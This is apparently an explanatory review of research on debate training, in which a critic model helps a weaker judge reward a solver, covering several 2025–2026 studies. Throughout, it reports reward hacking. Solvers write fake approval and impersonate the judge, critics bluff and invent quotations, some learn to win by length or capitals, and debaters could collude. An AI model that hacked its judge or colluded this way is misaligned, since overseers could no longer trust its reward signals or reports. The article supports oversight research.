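MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

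The judge in the example has an MCC of only 0.23. One that approved 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones would score 0.61. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in MCC during training as reward hacking. That criterion is a little too broad, because a solver that improves may leave only subtle errors, which are harder for any judge to detect. A fall in MCC is much more worrying if accuracy falls too.

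### What happened without a critic

When the judge saw only the solution, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained near that level. Training on true answers reached 77.3%. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points).

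That percentage is rough because the researchers trained on true answers only once, though they ran the version without a critic three times and the version with one four times. If the true-answer run had peaked at 75.9%, the lower bound of their estimate, the critic would have recovered 66% of the gap. They put the probability that the critic gave the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

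They consider the lack of a later fall more important than the extra two points, which is surely right for a developer who has no true answers to show when to stop training. However, some of the stability may come from slower learning, since the critic runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and only half of each batch for solutions. Training without a critic at an equally slow pace would show how much this matters.

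Without a critic, the solver's methods were crude. Its instructions still warned that an opponent called Bob would look for errors, and it learned to write Bob's approval into its own solutions, along with comments in the judge's voice. About 90% of solutions contained such an impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This illustrates how much more damage training can do than unoptimised rhetoric, which had only small effects on the judges that Hwang and colleagues tested.

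One of the printed problems concerns a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters during the day, letter 8 is typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 may already be typed by lunchtime or may arrive after some of the others have been typed. The solver assumes that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch and gets 128. The solver also writes that "Bob can't find flaws" and adds several imagined remarks about how easily the judge will follow the argument. The judge repeats the faulty reasoning and approves the solution.

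Such tricks spread easily because the same one works on every problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the solver's reward rose faster on the training problems, but its accuracy on new ones was worse. They also found that rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from true answers did. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. The models that learned to answer every problem with the same number had found a similar shortcut.

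### What the critic contributed

With a critic in the exchange, the solver stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The critic was most useful when it pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or not justified. In one example, the solver calculates the minimum of an expression as about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic explains that the calculation relies on a case that cannot occur. The judge correctly votes against the solution; the true minimum is about 15.97.

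The critic also learned to quibble, for instance about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles occasionally won a vote but rarely a majority. Most of its instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but hardly ever by the end, because it earned nothing for confirming a solution that the judge then approved. It behaved the same way when its instructions told it to make the strongest possible case against the solver. The reward overrode the instruction to confirm correct solutions, as rewards overrode instructions in El and Zou's experiment.

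Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier or later in training to see when each side stopped improving. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the solver for roughly the first 40%. They found no clear sign that each side was learning to beat the other's latest tactic while forgetting how to handle earlier ones.

### A weaker judge and dishonest players

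A critic should matter more to a judge that can't work out the answer alone. To test this, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC held up best when the solver could reply to the critic, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither, and accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a single critique. Rebuttals did not help the normal judge.

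The arguments on both sides were poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. The solver's rebuttals relied on bold type, capitals and accusations. The judge's judgments still depended more on the mathematics when it was given both sides, so the rebuttals may have worked by cancelling out some of the critic's bluffs.

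In another test, the instructions told the solver to hide a mistake in its work and give a wrong answer. At first it mostly complied, though it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in its solution. During training it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. This also happened without a critic, though accuracy held up better with one. The solver probably changed its behavior because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than defending a wrong answer.

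Under the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and made the judge less reliable, yet the solver's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues call all this a mild test. An agent can easily unlearn an instruction when following it lowers its reward, whereas an agent that had already learned to deceive might do so only when deception raised its reward.

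### When the critic hacks the judge

In the first attempts, which had no word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every exchange, because the judge tended to favor whichever one wrote more. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Even with word limits, the critic used capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject the solution because of some catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Kenton and colleagues think critics will usually learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

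The critic has an advantage because it goes second. It can adapt its attack to the solver's solution, while the solver has to write something that will survive any attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some merit in this, because it forces the solver to be overwhelmingly convincing. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the best case available whatever the truth. After training, a developer keeps only the solver's first answer, so they think it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the solver's answers improve.

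That argument is sound up to a point. Suppose that, without a critic, the judge approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and that a harsh critic lowers these rates to 50% and 10%. If 70% of answers are right, the critic reduces the judge's accuracy from 75% to 62%. But the solver now has a stronger incentive to be right, because a right answer earns 0.4 more than a wrong one on average, up from 0.3. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects nearly everything, the solver gains almost nothing by solving the problem. This may be what happened in the runs without word limits.

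Another problem with the argument is that one model plays both roles, so the model a developer keeps has spent half its training learning to win as the critic, partly by bluffing. In these experiments, the bluffing did not noticeably spread to its solutions, but mathematical solutions leave less room for bluffing than most kinds of writing. Separate models for the two roles would avoid the problem but would need twice the memory.

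Limiting critiques to 150 words kept training stable, though at that length the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But an error that depends on several earlier steps may take more than 150 words to explain, and a judge given only the conclusion has to trust the critic. The solver could then learn that such errors go unpunished. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the limit may let subtle flaws through, and they hope that different rules or better instructions for the judge will eventually replace it.

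A concurrent study by Wells and others had similarly mixed results. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate on mathematics problems, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms, and reward hacking got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues note that the starting model in that study could already solve and judge most of the problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues capped its private reasoning at 768 tokens. These conditions make the solver's gains hard to compare, but they explain less of the critic's behaviour, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic behaved the same way until they limited the length of its output.

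### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver. In preliminary runs they tried fixed critics, which a developer might prefer if training teaches the critic to bluff, and got results similar to or worse than those without any critic.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, reached a different result using selection instead of training. Its researchers took problems from programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, and collected 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. They used these to calculate what would happen if the solver and critic each submitted the best of several attempts, as scored by a weaker judge.

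On programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding one unselected critique to each solution removed this effect. Picking the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy, although the main experiments used only 28 problems, which may be too few to detect a small benefit.

The two findings may be compatible. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions is mild pressure compared with reinforcement learning, which gives the solver time to find what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training the critic may help only after the solver has learned to exploit the original critic.

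But letting the critic learn doesn't guarantee that honest arguments will win. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a protocol in which one agent breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Theorists had proved that honest play wins under certain assumptions, including that both agents choose their best strategies. In training, the agents instead exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled on uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn. They began with models of only 1 billion parameters, though, so lack of ability may explain part of the failure.

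### When a critique helps the judge

Even an honest critic doesn't help if it knows no more than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when critiques make verdicts more accurate, without training any models. In each test, a stronger model solved a problem, and a second copy of that model said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. The critic was free to agree and earned no reward, so it had no reason to attack correct work.

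They concluded that a critique helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of merely summarising it. The table uses figures from the same researchers' later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which added mathematics problems. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

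| Problems | Critic and judge | Solution only | Solution and one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.71 |
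| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Critiques clearly helped in four of the eight cases. Elasky and colleagues count more successes because they mainly compare debate with a solver defending its own answer unopposed. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did worse with this unopposed defence than with the solution alone, which made debate look better by comparison. The solution alone is the more relevant baseline for training, because that is what the judge saw in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic.

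The evidence for the second condition comes from transcripts of the original five cases. The gpt-oss judge checked the programs itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, and in 16% to 31% with one. The judges that benefited from a critic kept checking. But both conditions failed in the same two cases, so the study can't show whether either would be enough alone.

Judges may also check less thoroughly than they appear to. On the code problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is natural, since critics are more likely to be wrong about hard problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly accepting the critic's view. That does little harm while the critic is honest and usually right, but a critic rewarded for attacking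 every solution could exploit it.

Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that the judge is harder to fix than the critic. In a separate experiment, they trained the critic with the true answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when they rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change. The judge's task was also difficult, because it had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Finding a flaw in the reasoning doesn't settle that, so the judge may still have to solve the problem itself.

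### Tasks without answers to check

Debate training is meant for tasks with no answer key, such as open-ended research or judging the quality of writing. Kenton and colleagues did not test it on any such tasks, and they expect judges to find it harder in these cases to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. In mathematics, a critic can point to a line that doesn't follow from the one before. But a critic of a research proposal can always say that the evidence is too thin, and the judge can't quickly check whether that is fair.

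Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came somewhat closer to such tasks in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Human and AI judges chose between a true and a false claim about a little-known scientific or technological development outside the human participants' expertise, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing only one side didn't help them. Among language models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, and most of the others showed no comparable gain. Combining the models into panels didn't fix this, though a weighted vote among people reached 65.3% accuracy.

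This is a problem for debate training, which needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Even the human judges ended up only modestly more accurate than chance. However, nobody had trained the debaters or the judges, and the model judges had less room to improve because they started with much higher accuracy.

Another approach limits the critic's room for rhetoric. In *RLAC* (2025), a method for training on free-form writing tasks, the critic must name a specific, checkable requirement that the answer probably fails. An outside validator then tests whether it does, and the result trains both the critic and the model that wrote the answer. The critic can earn a reward for pointing out that a biography gives the wrong birth year, but not for insisting that the text is terrible. This protects only those aspects of quality that someone can turn into a test, and it relies on the validator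 instead of the judge.

Even with better verdicts, debaters would have some freedom in how they argue. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that rewarding the winning argument doesn't determine how a debater builds it. A debater with another aim could choose winning arguments that also serve that aim. Extra rewards for accurate statements may not prevent this if the debater values the other aim more. The rewards also wouldn't stop a solver and critic that already shared such an aim from working together to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore want debate training to begin before models are misaligned enough to collude.

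A developer would also have trouble adjusting the method without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues could confirm that their word limits worked because they could measure accuracy. Without known answers, a developer could see that a critic won every exchange, but could not easily tell whether it was pressuring the judge or the solutions were bad. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, kept out of training, as a substitute for the answer key. That would expose tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but not mistakes that both models make.
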